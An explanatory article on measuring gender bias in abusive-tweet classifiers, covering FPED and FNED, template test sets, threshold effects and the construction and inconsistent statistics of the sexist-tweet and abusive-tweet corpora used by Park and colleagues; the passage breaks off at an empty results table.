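# How dataset size, class balance and collection method shape gender bias in abusive-tweet corpora

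## Gender bias in an abuse classifier and how it is measured

*Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (Park, Shin and Fung, 2018) gives the example of a trained classifier that labeled the sentence "You are a good woman" as sexist. The classifier was meant to detect abusive language, which includes insults, hate speech, sexism and similar content. Websites and social media companies use such classifiers because people post more than moderators can read. The classifiers learn from a corpus, here a collection of tweets that each carry a label such as "sexist" or "none". Park and colleagues suspected that the word "woman" caused the error, since it appeared often in the corpus's sexist tweets and too rarely in harmless ones.

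They also trained classifiers on a second, larger corpus of abusive tweets and found far less gender bias. They attributed the difference "presumably" to the corpus's size, its balance between abusive and harmless tweets, and its systematic collection. Testing that explanation requires a precise definition of gender bias and a way to measure it.

### How a classifier learns from labelled tweets

An abuse classifier is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It gives each tweet a score between 0 and 1, where a high score indicates abuse. During training, a program repeatedly compares the scores of labelled tweets with their labels and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This procedure does not distinguish words that make a tweet abusive from words that just often appear in abusive tweets. If "woman" occurs mostly in tweets labelled "sexist", scoring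 the word high reduces the training error, so the weights shift to give it a higher score.

Before any of this, the words have to become numbers. Word embeddings give each word a vector, which is a list of numbers (300 in Park and colleagues' networks), and words that occur in similar surroundings get similar vectors. A developer can start with random vectors and adjust them during training, or use ready-made vectors learned from other text. Park and colleagues tried random vectors, word2vec vectors learned from Google News, and FastText vectors learned from Wikipedia.

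Pretrained word vectors contain information about words that a small corpus lacks. A classifier trained on abusive tweets containing "disgusting" can give "filthy" a high score even if that word was not in its training data, because the two words have similar vectors. The vectors also carry over associations from the text they were trained on, including gender stereotypes, which earlier research had found in word2vec. In Park and colleagues' experiments, pretrained vectors improved accuracy but tended to widen the gap between the genders on the sexist tweets.

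### Errors, thresholds and AUC

The classifier flags every tweet that scores above a chosen threshold. A false positive is a harmless tweet that it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of all harmless tweets that it flags. A false negative is an abusive tweet that it misses, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of all abusive tweets that it misses. With a lower threshold, the classifier catches more abusive tweets but also flags more harmless ones.

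AUC ("area under the curve") measures a classifier's performance without depending on a threshold. It is the probability that a random abusive text scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, if two abusive tweets score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the abusive tweet scores higher in three of the four abusive–harmless pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

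### What counts as gender bias

Gender bias here means that a classifier's errors differ between sentences that mention women and sentences that mention men. The sentences are identical except for gender words such as "woman", "man", "female" and "he".

The idea of unintended bias comes from *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017) by Dixon, Li and colleagues, who worked at Google's Jigsaw unit on a classifier for toxic comments on Wikipedia discussion pages. They say a classifier has unintended bias if it performs better on comments with some identity terms than on comments with others. They distinguish this from the bias every classifier is meant to have. A toxicity classifier should give toxic comments higher scores, but the scores should not depend on which group a comment mentions.

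Bias in a classifier is distinct from unfairness, which depends on how people use the scores. Suppose a classifier gives high scores to comments containing "gay", whether or not they are toxic. On a site that deletes high-scoring comments, people can't easily discuss topics that require the word. On a site where moderators check the highest-scoring comments first and publish each one once it is checked, these comments appear sooner and other commenters wait longer. If the site publishes all the checked comments in one batch, the bias may harm no commenter. Measuring a classifier's bias is therefore not enough to determine its harm, which has to be worked out for each use.

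Research on gender and abusive language also covers several neighbouring problems that are easy to mistake for this one.

A classifier may make more errors on tweets *by* women, whatever those tweets are about. To study this, Huang, Xing and colleagues (2020), in *Multilingual Twitter Corpus and Baselines for Evaluating Demographic Bias in Hate Speech*, assembled hate speech corpora in five languages and added each author's gender, as estimated by software from the profile photo. Marcé and Poliak (2022), in *On Gender Biases in Offensive Language Classification Models*, instead put phrases such as "Vanessa tweeted" or "Matthew tweeted" in front of 860 test tweets. Their three classifiers flagged slightly more of the versions with male names, by 0.35 to 0.49 percentage points. This is the opposite direction to the error on "You are a good woman".

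A classifier can learn gender bias from prejudiced labellers who judge tweets about women by a harsher standard, but the bias can also arise without them. Even if every label in a corpus is defensible, a classifier trained on it still learns to treat the word "woman" as a sign of sexism if nearly all the tweets containing that word are sexist. Differences between labellers are not always due to prejudice, either. In *Whose Judgments Count?*, Chen and Lee (2026) analysed the judgments of 16,221 Americans on 102,463 online comments. The probability of wanting a given comment removed was 0.33 for women and 0.30 for men, although women did not perceive more toxicity in the comments.

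A classifier can miss misogyny without being gender-biased, for example if it misses 40% of insults to women and 40% of the same insults to men. A classifier that treats the word "woman" as a sign of abuse will, if anything, miss fewer insults to women. Missed misogyny is still a problem in current systems, which often use large language models that follow a written instruction instead of training on labelled tweets. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four such models on 421 sentence patterns, each filled in with seven groups, including women, Muslims and immigrants. Two of the models missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about the other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. One of these two classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. Differences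 in false alarms largely disappeared when the wording was the same for every group. These results show an error close to the reverse of the one from 2018, but they do not measure the gap between women and men, because men were not among the seven groups.

### Why held-out tweets hide the bias

Developers usually set part of a corpus aside before training and test the finished classifier on it. This works well for most faults but fails for gender bias, because the held-out tweets were collected through the same search and labelled in the same way as the training tweets, so they share the same skew.

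If 90 of every 100 tweets containing "woman" in a corpus are sexist, the held-out part will have about the same proportion. A classifier that flags every tweet with the word will then be right on about nine out of ten of them, and this shortcut raises its test score. In ordinary conversation, where most sentences about women are harmless, the same classifier will be wrong most of the time. Park and colleagues' classifiers for sexist tweets had an AUC of around 0.9 on held-out tweets and mostly a little over 0.6 on a test set without the skew.

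A single overall score hides gender bias, but comparing results on held-out tweets by gender can reveal some of it. In *Towards Fairer NLP Models*, Sobhani and Delany (2024) trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on 80% of a corpus of about 17,000 tweets labelled as sexist, racist or neither, and held out the rest. They sorted the held-out tweets by the gender of the person mentioned, using grammatical patterns that contain gender words. The classifier correctly identified harmless tweets about women 8.6 percentage points less often than those about men, and it correctly identified offensive tweets about women 9.3 points more often.

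This method uses sentences people really wrote, but the tweets about women and the tweets about men may differ in topic, tone and length as well as in gender. Any of these other differences could produce part of the gap.

### How a template test set works

Researchers write the test sentences themselves so that they can hold everything but gender constant. Dixon and colleagues composed short patterns with a gap for an identity term, some harmless ("I am a … person, ask me anything") and some toxic ("I hate all …"). They put each of about fifty terms into every gap, which produced about 77,000 sentences. Half of the sentences were toxic, and every term appeared in the same toxic and harmless patterns.

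Park and colleagues adapted the published code to gender. Their procedure had these steps:

1. Write patterns with one slot for a gender word and, in most of them, another for an adjective or verb, such as "You are a (adjective) (gender word)" or "Being (gender word) is (adjective)".
2. Fill the second slot from two lists. One holds offensive words such as "disgusting", "filthy" and "idiotic", the other neutral or friendly ones such as "great", "nice" and "respect". The choice of list fixes whether the sentence counts as abusive.
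3. Complete each sentence twice, once with a female word and once with its male partner: "woman" and "man", "female" and "male".

The test set contains 576 pairs of sentences, or 1,152 sentences in total, with a balance of abusive and harmless ones. The sentences in each pair differ only in the gender word and have the same correct label. If the classifier flags "You are a nice woman" but not "You are a nice man", the gender word must have caused the difference.

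### FPED and FNED

Dixon and colleagues sum up the results in two numbers, the false positive equality difference and the false negative equality difference:

$$\mathrm{FPED}=\sum_{t\in T}\left|\mathrm{FPR}-\mathrm{FPR}_t\right| \qquad\qquad \mathrm{FNED}=\sum_{t\in T}\left|\mathrm{FNR}-\mathrm{FNR}_t\right|$$

T is the set of groups, which for Park and colleagues are male and female. FPR is the false positive rate on the whole template test set, and FPR<sub>t</sub> is the rate on the sentences with gender t. FNR and FNR<sub>t</sub> are the corresponding false negative rates. Each measure adds up the absolute differences between each group's rate and the overall rate.

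With two genders and equally many test sentences for each, the formula collapses into something simpler. The overall rate is then the midpoint of the two:

$$\mathrm{FPR}=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathrm{FPR}_{\text{female}}+\mathrm{FPR}_{\text{male}}\right)$$

Each gender lies half the gap away from the midpoint, and the two halves add up to the whole:

$$\mathrm{FPED}=\left|\mathrm{FPR}_{\text{female}}-\mathrm{FPR}_{\text{male}}\right|$$

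The same is true of FNED. The result also holds when the numbers are unequal. If women account for a share *w* of the harmless sentences, the two distances are (1 − *w*) times the gap and *w* times the gap, which sum to the gap.

Here is an invented example on a test set of Park and colleagues' size, with half of the 576 pairs harmless and half abusive.

| | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
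| Harmless sentences | 288 | 288 | 576 |
| of these, flagged | 144 | 72 | 216 |
| False positive rate | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Abusive sentences | 288 | 288 | 576 |
| of these, missed | 36 | 108 | 144 |
| False negative rate | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.25 |

FPED is |0.375 − 0.50| + |0.375 − 0.25| = 0.25, which is the difference between 0.50 and 0.25. FNED is |0.25 − 0.125| + |0.25 − 0.375| = 0.25. Both differences arise because this classifier leans towards calling any sentence about women abusive, so it raises more false alarms about them and misses fewer insults to them.

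The absolute value signs remove the direction of the bias, so a classifier equally biased against men would also score 0.25. Park and colleagues therefore had to report separately that the bias was towards female words in all their experiments. Wang and Song's measure keeps the sign. They take a group's error on a given pattern and subtract the average error of the other groups on that pattern. For two genders, this would be the difference between the errors for women and men.

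A low FPED does not mean that a classifier is good. A classifier that flags everything has an FPED of zero, and so does one that wrongly flags ten sentences that mention women and ten others that mention men. It therefore makes sense to report an accuracy measure as well, as Park and colleagues do with the AUC on the template sentences.

Both measures are sums, so they grow with the number of groups. Neither can exceed 1 with two genders, but a value of 7 is possible with fifty identity terms, so values from the two tests are not comparable.

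### How the threshold moves the result

Error rates can be computed only after a threshold is set. Dixon and colleagues, and later Park and colleagues, used the equal-error-rate threshold, the score at which the false positive rate equals the false negative rate. This rule is reasonable because it treats both errors alike and keeps the researcher from picking a flattering value, but it requires a set of texts on which to compute the two rates. Dixon and colleagues computed them on their general test set of Wikipedia comments, then applied the resulting threshold to the templates. Park and colleagues state the rule but do not name the set they used.

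The choice of set can matter a good deal, because a classifier may score short artificial sentences in quite another range than real tweets. Take four harmless sentences that score 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 in the male version, and suppose that the female word adds 0.15 to each, for 0.25, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.55. The classifier's preference is the same throughout. Yet the FPED comes out differently at each threshold:

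- at 0.60 it flags nothing, and FPED is 0;
- at 0.50 it flags one female version and no male one, and FPED is 0.25;
- at 0.42 it flags two female versions and still no male one, and FPED is 0.50;
- at 0.05 it flags all eight sentences, and FPED is back to 0.

A site that sets a high threshold to avoid wrongful deletions may therefore see much less bias, or more, than a researcher who measured it at equal error rates. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) warn in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* that the choice of threshold "can drastically change results". A score can also change a lot without crossing the threshold, which is why Marcé and Poliak looked at shifts in scores as well as in decisions.

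### Measures without a threshold

Computing AUC separately for each group does not reveal whether a classifier scores one group higher than another. Dixon and colleagues describe a hypothetical classifier that scores comments containing "short" much higher than those containing "tall" or "average", whether or not they are toxic. It ranks the comments well within each group, so the AUC is 0.93 for all three. When the comments are pooled, the AUC drops to 0.79 because harmless comments with "short" outscore toxic ones with "tall". The pooled AUC indicates a problem but does not identify which word causes it.

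They proposed pinned AUC. For each word, this is the AUC on a sample of comments containing the word combined with an equally large sample of all comments. In the imagined case, "tall" and "average" get 0.84 and "short" gets 0.79, so the lowest score correctly falls on "short".

Two years later, in a correction titled *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias*, the same team (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) showed that pinned AUC is a weighted average of four AUCs, with weights that depend on how many abusive and harmless texts each group has. When few harmless texts in the test set contain a word, the comparison that would expose false alarms gets little weight. The team tested an early version of Perspective, Jigsaw's public toxicity classifier. After they deleted half of the harmless sentences containing "gay" from the test set, the pinned AUC for the word rose from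 0.87 to 0.91, even though the classifier had not changed. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, a 2022 survey, presents pinned AUC as a way to rank groups by the bias against them. That is safe on template sets, where every group has the same share of abusive sentences, but not on real text, where the shares differ. In the 1.8 million online comments that accompany *Nuanced Metrics*, 8% of all comments were toxic, compared with 13.7% of those that mention women and 21.3% of those that mention transgender people.

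*Nuanced Metrics* replaces the single number with several. Three of them are AUCs computed on selected parts of the test set. "Background" in their names means all texts that do not mention the group.

- **Subgroup AUC** uses only texts that mention the group. A low value means that the classifier cannot tell abuse of the group from harmless talk about it.
- **BPSN AUC** (background positive, subgroup negative) sets harmless texts about the group against abusive texts from the background. A low value points to false alarms, the error in "You are a good woman".
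- **BNSP AUC** (background negative, subgroup positive) sets abusive texts about the group against harmless background texts. A low value points to missed abuse.

The other two measures, the average equality gaps, compare texts with the same label. The first is the probability that a random harmless text about the group scores higher than a random harmless text from the background, minus one half. It runs from −0.5 to 0.5 and is ideally zero. The second is the same measure for abusive texts. The gaps detect score shifts too small to affect the AUCs. In the early version of Perspective, harmless template sentences with "black" had a BPSN AUC of 0.99 but a gap of 0.26. They usually scored higher than other harmless sentences, though still below nearly all abusive ones. For "homosexual", the BPSN AUC was 0.43, so a harmless sentence with that word scored above an abusive sentence without it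 more often than not.

Park and colleagues compared the two corpora before these measures were introduced, and their conclusions about fairness are based on FPED and FNED at one threshold.

### What templates miss

Templates are useful because they vary one word and fix the rest, but they produce sentences that hardly anyone writes, and different wording can give different results. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) rewrote five of the Jigsaw patterns in 43 ways that kept the meaning, for example by changing "is a" to "can be described as a". On the same classifier, FPED summed over all identity terms fell from 7.69 to 5.78, and FNED rose from 1.22 to 2.77. Changes of that size could easily reverse the ranking of two similar classifiers. The difference that Park and colleagues found between their corpora was several times larger,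 so the choice of wording probably does not explain it, though the second decimal place of their results is not very informative.

The problem persists in newer models. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) tested language models for bias about places and reworded its templates to check the results. One model, GPT-6 Luna, showed consistently low bias across the versions. But when the rating scale was reversed, it refused to rate the intelligence of people at given coordinates 61% of the time, up from 10%.

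A classifier can also go wrong in more ways on real comments than on templates. When Borkan and colleagues ran Perspective on human-labelled comments, they found more bias than on templates, and more variation between groups. The groups that fared worst were broadly the same in both tests. So templates seem good at finding large faults tied to a particular word, but less good at showing how large those faults will be in use.

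Sobhani and Delany argue that template sentences do not reflect what the corpora contain. Their BERT classifier for sexist and racist tweets reached an average accuracy of 82.7% on held-out tweets and 68.6% on templates modelled on Park and colleagues'. The drop may come from gender bias or from the strangeness of the template sentences. The gap between the genders is less affected by this strangeness because both sentences in a pair are equally strange, which is a good reason to trust FPED and FNED over the template AUC as evidence of gender bias.

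Template results are harder to interpret when a classifier was trained on labels for sexism, because the templates are labelled for abuse. "You are a disgusting man" counts as abusive in the test set, but a person looking for sexist tweets might well have treated it as an ordinary insult and left it unmarked. A classifier that has learned that person's standard will be scored as missing this sentence, but will catch "You are a disgusting woman". Part of a sexism classifier's FNED may therefore reflect how sexism was defined in its training data, which is a less serious problem than a learned false association between gender and abuse. FPED is less affected, because "You are a nice woman" is harmless by either standard.

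Templates also omit context, such as who is speaking and to whom. This matters most for words that are insults only when certain people say them. *Harmful speech detection by language models exhibits gender-queer dialect bias* introduces 109 templates with non-derogatory uses of LGBTQ+ slurs. Swapping "man" for "woman" cannot produce sentences of this kind.

Park and colleagues' pairs leave out non-binary people. The method can include them, and Dixon and colleagues' list already had "nonbinary" and "transgender" on it. Results for women and men do not carry over to non-binary people. *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* (2021) explains that words for non-binary genders are so rare in text that language models learn unstable, nearly meaningless vectors for them. A classifier could therefore have an FPED of zero on "man" and "woman"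 and still give erratic results on a sentence about a non-binary person.

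## How the sexist-tweet and abusive-tweet corpora were built

Park and colleagues took both corpora from researchers who wanted to detect hate speech and abuse, not to study gender bias. The two teams found their tweets in different ways, gave the labelling to different people and used different labels. The corpora therefore differ in much more than size and class balance, and even those two properties are hard to state exactly because each corpus exists in several versions.

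### The sexist-tweet corpus

Most of this corpus comes from Waseem and Hovy (2016), in *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?* They began by searching Twitter by hand for common slurs and other terms about religious, sexual, gender and ethnic minorities. In the results they noted which terms kept turning up in hateful tweets, and which few users posted a lot of them. They then settled on 17 search terms and collected matching English tweets for two months through Twitter's public search interface. The terms are a mixed lot:

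- Five come from arguments about women and feminism: "feminazi", "WomenAgainstFeminism", "notallmen", "blameonenotall" and "gamergate", the name of a harassment campaign against women in the video game industry.
- Six concern race, religion or immigration, among them "immigrant", "asian drive", "islam terrorism" and a racial slur.
- Four are spellings of "victim card" and "race card", phrases with which people dismiss complaints of discrimination.
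- "sjw" stands for "social justice warrior", a mocking name for progressive activists.
- "MKR" stands for *My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian television cooking show. Its female contestants attracted many sexist tweets.

The searches returned 136,052 tweets. Waseem and Hovy labelled 16,914 of them, about one in eight, and give no rule for how they chose these. They marked 3,383 as sexist, 1,972 as racist and 11,559 as neither.

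Waseem and Hovy left the classes unequal on purpose to keep the corpus realistic, but its class balance is realistic only for the tweets their searches found. Nearly a third of the labelled tweets count as hate speech, whereas the paper on the other corpus estimates that abusive tweets make up between 0.1% and 3% of Twitter, depending on the label. The harmless tweets come from the same searches as the hateful ones, so the corpus contains no random sample of ordinary conversation. Waseem and Hovy saw this as an advantage because it would bring in harmless tweets that contain sensitive words, such as one arguing against banning Muslims from entering a country.

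The sexist tweets came from 613 users and the racist ones from only nine. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, found that in their copy of the corpus, two accounts had written 2,268 of the sexist tweets and one account had written nearly all the racist ones.

Waseem and Hovy did the labelling themselves, using eleven tests that they based partly on critical race theory. They counted a tweet as offensive if it met any one of these. A polite tweet could count as sexist, because the tests included negatively stereotyping a minority, trying to silence one, defending sexism or xenophobia, and supporting a hashtag such as "#BanIslam", as well as using a sexist or racial slur.

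An outside reviewer, a 25-year-old student of gender studies, then checked the labels. Waseem (2016) reports in *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?* that she reviewed only the tweets the two authors had marked as hateful. She could dispute a "sexist" label, but she could not find sexist tweets among the 11,559 that the authors had labeled harmless. Waseem listed a review of those tweets as future work.

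The same paper extends the corpus. Waseem took 6,909 tweets from the original pool, in whatever order the database returned them. Of these, 2,876 already had a label from the first round, so the extension added 4,033 new tweets. Two groups labelled all 6,909. The first was feminist and anti-racist activists, who applied the eleven tests and could skip a tweet if they were unsure. The second was workers on CrowdFlower, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Both groups had a fourth label, "both", for tweets that were racist and sexist.

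The activists labelled 13.1% of the tweets sexist, and the crowd workers labelled 19.0% sexist by majority vote. Anyone who uses the extension has to choose between the two sets of labels. Park and colleagues describe the annotators of their sexist tweets as experts, which suggests that they used the activists' labels rather than the crowd workers'.

### The unexplained 33%

Together, the two rounds of labelling cover 20,947 different tweets. Waseem and Hovy published only each tweet's ID and label, so other researchers have to fetch the text from Twitter. They usually end up with fewer tweets, because tweets disappear when users delete them or lose their accounts. This probably explains why Park and colleagues report about 18,000.

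The published description of the sexist-tweet corpus does not explain its class balance. According to that description, the corpus keeps only the "sexist" samples and drops the racist ones, and 33% of its tweets are positive, meaning that the classifier should flag them. In Waseem and Hovy's counts, however, sexist tweets make up 3,383 of the 14,942 tweets that are either sexist or neither, which is 22.6%. The share reaches 31.7% only if the racist tweets stay in and count as positive.

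Two of the same authors, Park and Fung, had earlier merged the original corpus with the extension in *One-step and Two-step Classification for Abusive Language Detection on Twitter* (2017). The merged corpus has 12,427 tweets with neither label, 2,059 racist tweets and 3,864 sexist tweets. (Another part of their table swaps the last two numbers, but Waseem and Hovy's counts show that sexist tweets are the larger group.) The total is 18,350, which matches the rounded 18,000 in the later paper. For one classifier, Park and Fung combined the racist and sexist tweets into a single "abusive" class of 5,923, or 32.3% of the total. Dividing by 18,000 instead gives 32.9%.

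| Version of the sexist-tweet corpus | Positive class | Tweets | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | sexist, without the racist tweets | 14,942 | 22.6% |
| Waseem and Hovy | sexist and racist | 16,914 | 31.7% |
| Park and Fung | sexist, without the racist tweets | 16,291 | 23.7% |
| Park and Fung | sexist and racist | 18,350 | 32.3% |
| Park and colleagues | "sexist" | 18,000 | 33% |
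| Wiegand and colleagues | sexist and racist | 16,165 | 35.3% |

The 33% figure almost certainly includes the racist tweets, because the two source corpora do not contain enough sexist ones to reach it. At 33%, a corpus of 18,000 tweets would contain about 5,900 sexist tweets. Waseem and Hovy found 3,383, and the extension adds at most about 1,400, even when using the crowd workers' labels, including the "both" tweets and counting every tweet from the overlap twice.

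It is unclear whether Park and colleagues trained their classifiers on the racist tweets. They may have described the whole merged corpus in their table of statistics and removed the racist tweets afterwards, which would have left roughly 16,300 tweets for training, 24% of them positive. Or they may have kept the racist tweets as positives, contrary to their own description. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020), a later paper on reducing bias, reports processing the corpus in the same way as Park and colleagues and ending up with 12,097 tweets, 24.7% of them sexist. Following the written description gives about the same result, but neither paper shows what Park and colleagues did in 2018.

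Whether the corpus includes Waseem and Hovy's racist tweets probably matters little for the word "woman". The ten most frequent words in those tweets are nearly all about Islam and Judaism, and none is a gender word, so adding or removing the tweets should hardly change which words appear near "woman". The choice does matter a good deal for any argument about class balance, since the share of positives is a third with the racist tweets and just under a quarter without them.

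The figures reported for other copies of the corpus are also inconsistent. Waseem gives the shares in the original corpus as 11.6% racist, 22.6% sexist and 68.3% neither. These add up to 102.5% because only the sexist share is calculated from a total that excludes the racist tweets. Wiegand and colleagues' copy has fewer tweets than the original but about 5,700 abusive ones, some 350 more than Waseem and Hovy counted, so it must include tweets or labels from another source, perhaps the extension.

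### The abusive-tweet corpus

For *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior* (2018), Founta, Djouvas and colleagues recorded everything in Twitter's free public stream, rather than searching for particular tweets. The stream carried 1% of all traffic, and they collected 32 million tweets from 30 March to 9 April 2017.

A program then removed spam, non-English tweets, tweets with hardly any text, and retweets that added nothing new. It also computed a few properties of each remaining tweet. The two that mattered later were a sentiment score, for how positive or negative the wording was, and the number of offensive words, which the program counted using two online dictionaries of hateful terms and swear words.

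A purely random sample of the remaining tweets would have contained very little abuse. Searching for hateful words would have found more, but Founta and colleagues objected that this biases a corpus. As a compromise, they used what they call boosted random sampling. They took a random sample and added tweets that contained at least one offensive word and had a strongly negative sentiment score (below −0.7, where −1 is the minimum). The published version has 70,000 random tweets and 10,000 boosted ones.

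### From seven labels to four

Before paying for labels on the whole corpus, Founta and colleagues tested which labels crowd workers could tell apart. Earlier research on online abuse had used many terms with overlapping meanings, often without explaining the choice. The team started with seven labels: offensive, abusive, hateful, aggressive, cyberbullying, spam and normal. Workers on CrowdFlower read a definition of each and labelled a trial set of 300 tweets, a third of them boosted.

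In the first round, five workers judged whether each tweet was normal, spam or inappropriate. If they chose "inappropriate", they picked one or more of the five kinds of abuse or suggested their own. The workers agreed well overall, but mostly because so many of the tweets were plainly normal or spam. For the second round, Founta and colleagues therefore kept only the 88 tweets that the workers had clearly found inappropriate and asked for 10 to 20 judgments on each. The workers disagreed about most of these tweets, so it seems they could recognise abuse but not sort it into the five kinds.

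The team then computed how often the labels occurred together and how strongly they were correlated, and made three changes to the list:

- They dropped "cyberbullying". Workers rarely chose it, and it never won a majority on any tweet. By its definition it also consists of repeated behaviour, which nobody can see in a single tweet.
- They merged "offensive", "abusive" and "aggressive", because workers kept using them for the same tweets. To pick a name for the merged label they ran the task once with each of the three words. The results were similar, and they chose "abusive".
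- They kept "hateful" separate. Workers did confuse it with other labels, but it was not significantly correlated with any of them, and its definition is narrower, since it requires an attack on a group or its members because of race, religion, gender or a similar attribute.

A third round on the same 300 tweets, using only the four remaining labels (abusive, hateful, normal and spam), produced much better agreement. Founta and colleagues then had the full corpus labelled with these four labels, collecting five judgments per tweet and keeping the most frequent label. Crowd workers supplied all the labels in this corpus, but not all of those in the sexist-tweet corpus.

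None of the four labels is specifically for sexism. A sexist tweet may be labelled "hateful" because it demeans women as a group or "abusive" because it is crude, and a politely worded stereotype may well be labelled "normal". Park and colleagues reduced the four labels to two by combining "abusive" with "hateful" and "normal" with "spam". Their classifiers therefore learned to detect sexism from one corpus and all kinds of rudeness and hatred from the other.

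### How much of the abusive-tweet corpus is abusive

Park and colleagues report 60,000 tweets, of which 18.5% are abusive or hateful. Others who used the corpus found quite different shares.

| Version of the abusive-tweet corpus | Tweets | Abusive or hateful | Share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founta and colleagues, preprint | 100,000 | 43.8% | judgments |
| Founta and colleagues, published paper | 80,000 | 18.5% | judgments |
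| Park and colleagues | 60,000 | 18.5% | tweets, as stated |
| Wiegand and colleagues | 59,357 | 14.1% | tweets |
| Sap and colleagues | 99,996 | 32.1% | tweets |

The published paper's figures of 11% abusive and 7.5% hateful are shares of the workers' individual judgments, five for each tweet. Park and colleagues give the same numbers as shares of tweets, so they seem to have copied them from the paper instead of counting the labels in their own data.

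The share of abusive judgments can differ a lot from the share of abusive tweets. Suppose five workers judge each of ten tweets. Two tweets get five votes for "abusive", three get two votes for "abusive" and three for "normal", and the other five get only "normal" votes. Then 16 of the 50 judgments are "abusive", or 32%, but only two of the ten tweets are abusive by majority vote, or 20%. A corpus with 18.5% abusive judgments could easily have 14.1% abusive tweets, the share Wiegand and colleagues counted. Since their copy is nearly the same size as Park and colleagues' 60,000, the true share of abusive tweets in the 2018 experiments may well have been close to 14%.

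Neither team's paper explains the figure of 60,000 tweets, which differs from the 80,000 in the published corpus paper. Both teams may have downloaded the corpus after about a quarter of the tweets had disappeared from Twitter, or they may have had an early release of 60,000 tweets.

The 32% comes from a larger release, for which *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) lists 27,150 abusive, 4,965 hateful, 14,030 spam and 53,851 harmless tweets. Founta and colleagues have posted several versions of about 100,000 tweets on Zenodo, a public archive for research data, under titles that begin with each version's status. They uploaded *Deprecated Dataset* (2018) in April 2018 as an "updated version of the original dataset", and *Invalid Dataset* (2019) a year later. They have since withdrawn both and replaced them with *Public Dataset* (2020), which gives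 the tweets' identification numbers, and *Restricted Dataset* (2020), which gives their text, labels and vote counts to researchers who apply for access. They added the text because so many tweets could no longer be downloaded.

The Zenodo descriptions do not give the source of the extra 20,000 tweets, but the published paper contains a strong hint. Founta and colleagues planned to add more boosted tweets, because these carry most of the information about abuse. They also compared 10,000 random tweets with 10,000 boosted ones. Almost half of all judgments on these 20,000 tweets were "abusive" or "hateful", and the random tweets contributed only about 4%. If that 4% is a share of the combined judgments, as the other numbers in the comparison suggest, "abusive" or "hateful" made up about 8% of the judgments on random tweets and 80 to 90% of those on boosted tweets.

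With seven random tweets for every boosted one, these rates imply that 17 to 18% of tweets in the corpus would be abusive, close to the reported 18.5%. At these rates, the boosted tweets, an eighth of the corpus, contain about three fifths of its abuse.

They also fit the larger release. If 18.5% of the first 80,000 tweets were abusive or hateful, that makes 14,800. Sap and colleagues' table has 32,115, so about 17,300 of the 20,000 added tweets, or 87%, would have to be abusive or hateful. Random tweets could not come near that share but boosted ones could, so the added tweets were probably nearly all boosted. The calculation is rough because it treats shares of judgments as shares of tweets. It fails with Wiegand and colleagues' 14.1%, because the added tweets would then have to include more than 20,000 abusive ones. One possible reason for their lower figure is that abusive tweets disappear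 from Twitter faster than others, so their copy had lost more of them.

Founta and colleagues' preprint of February 2018 describes a corpus of 100,000 tweets, 10% of them boosted, with 30.3% of judgments abusive and 13.5% hateful. These figures cannot all be right. Even if every judgment on the boosted tweets were "abusive" or "hateful", more than a third of the judgments on the random tweets would also have to be, yet Founta and colleagues stress how little abuse the random tweets contain. The percentages appear to be those of the half-random, half-boosted comparison, which the published paper reports separately from the results for the whole corpus.

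About 8,000 of the 100,000 rows in the current release repeat the text of another row, leaving about 92,000 distinct texts. The repeats come from retweets, which the original filter was supposed to remove. Splitting the release at random will put some of the same texts in both the training and test sets, which slightly inflates a classifier's scores.

Which corpus has the larger share of positives depends on the versions compared. Park and colleagues report 33% for the sexist-tweet corpus and 18.5% for the abusive-tweet corpus. Without its racist tweets, the sexist-tweet corpus drops to 24%, which is still above the 14 to 18.5% in the smaller versions of the abusive-tweet corpus but below the 32% in the 100,000-tweet release.

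## The comparison that credited size, class balance and collection

Park and colleagues trained nine kinds of classifier on each corpus, one for each combination of three neural networks and three sets of word vectors. They trained each kind ten times and averaged the results, because a network's random starting weights make its results vary slightly between runs.

The networks read a tweet in different ways:

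- The convolutional neural network (CNN) slides filters across the tweet, three to five words at a time. Each filter responds to a certain kind of phrase, and the network keeps only its strongest response anywhere in the tweet (max-pooling).
- The gated recurrent unit (GRU) reads the words in order and updates a running summary of the tweet after each one.
- The α-GRU reads the tweet both forwards and backwards and gives each word a weight, so that some words count for more in the final score (self-attention).

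Park and colleagues chose each network's settings by its AUC on tweets from the same corpus. When the corpus is skewed, this favours settings that help the network use the skew to classify tweets.

### Results on the two corpora

On the sexist-tweet corpus, they measured:

| Network | Word vectors | Held-out AUC | Template AUC | FNED | FPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | random | 0.881 | 0.572 | 0.261 | 0.249 |
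| CNN | FastText | 0.906 | 0.620 | 0.323 | 0.327 |
| CNN | word2vec | 0.906 | 0.635 | 0.305 | 0.263 |
| GRU | random | 0.854 | 0.536 | 0.132 | 0.136 |
| GRU | FastText | 0.887 | 0.661 | 0.312 | 0.284 |
| GRU | word2vec | 0.887 | 0.633 | 0.301 | 0.254 |
| α-GRU | random | 0.868 | 0.586 | 0.236 | 0.219 |
| α-GRU | FastText | 0.891 | 0.639 | 0.324 | 0.365 |
| α-GRU | word2vec | 0.890 | 0.631 | 0.315 | 0.306 |

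On the abusive-tweet corpus, the same nine combinations gave:

| Network | Word vectors | Held-out AUC | Template AUC | FNED | FPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
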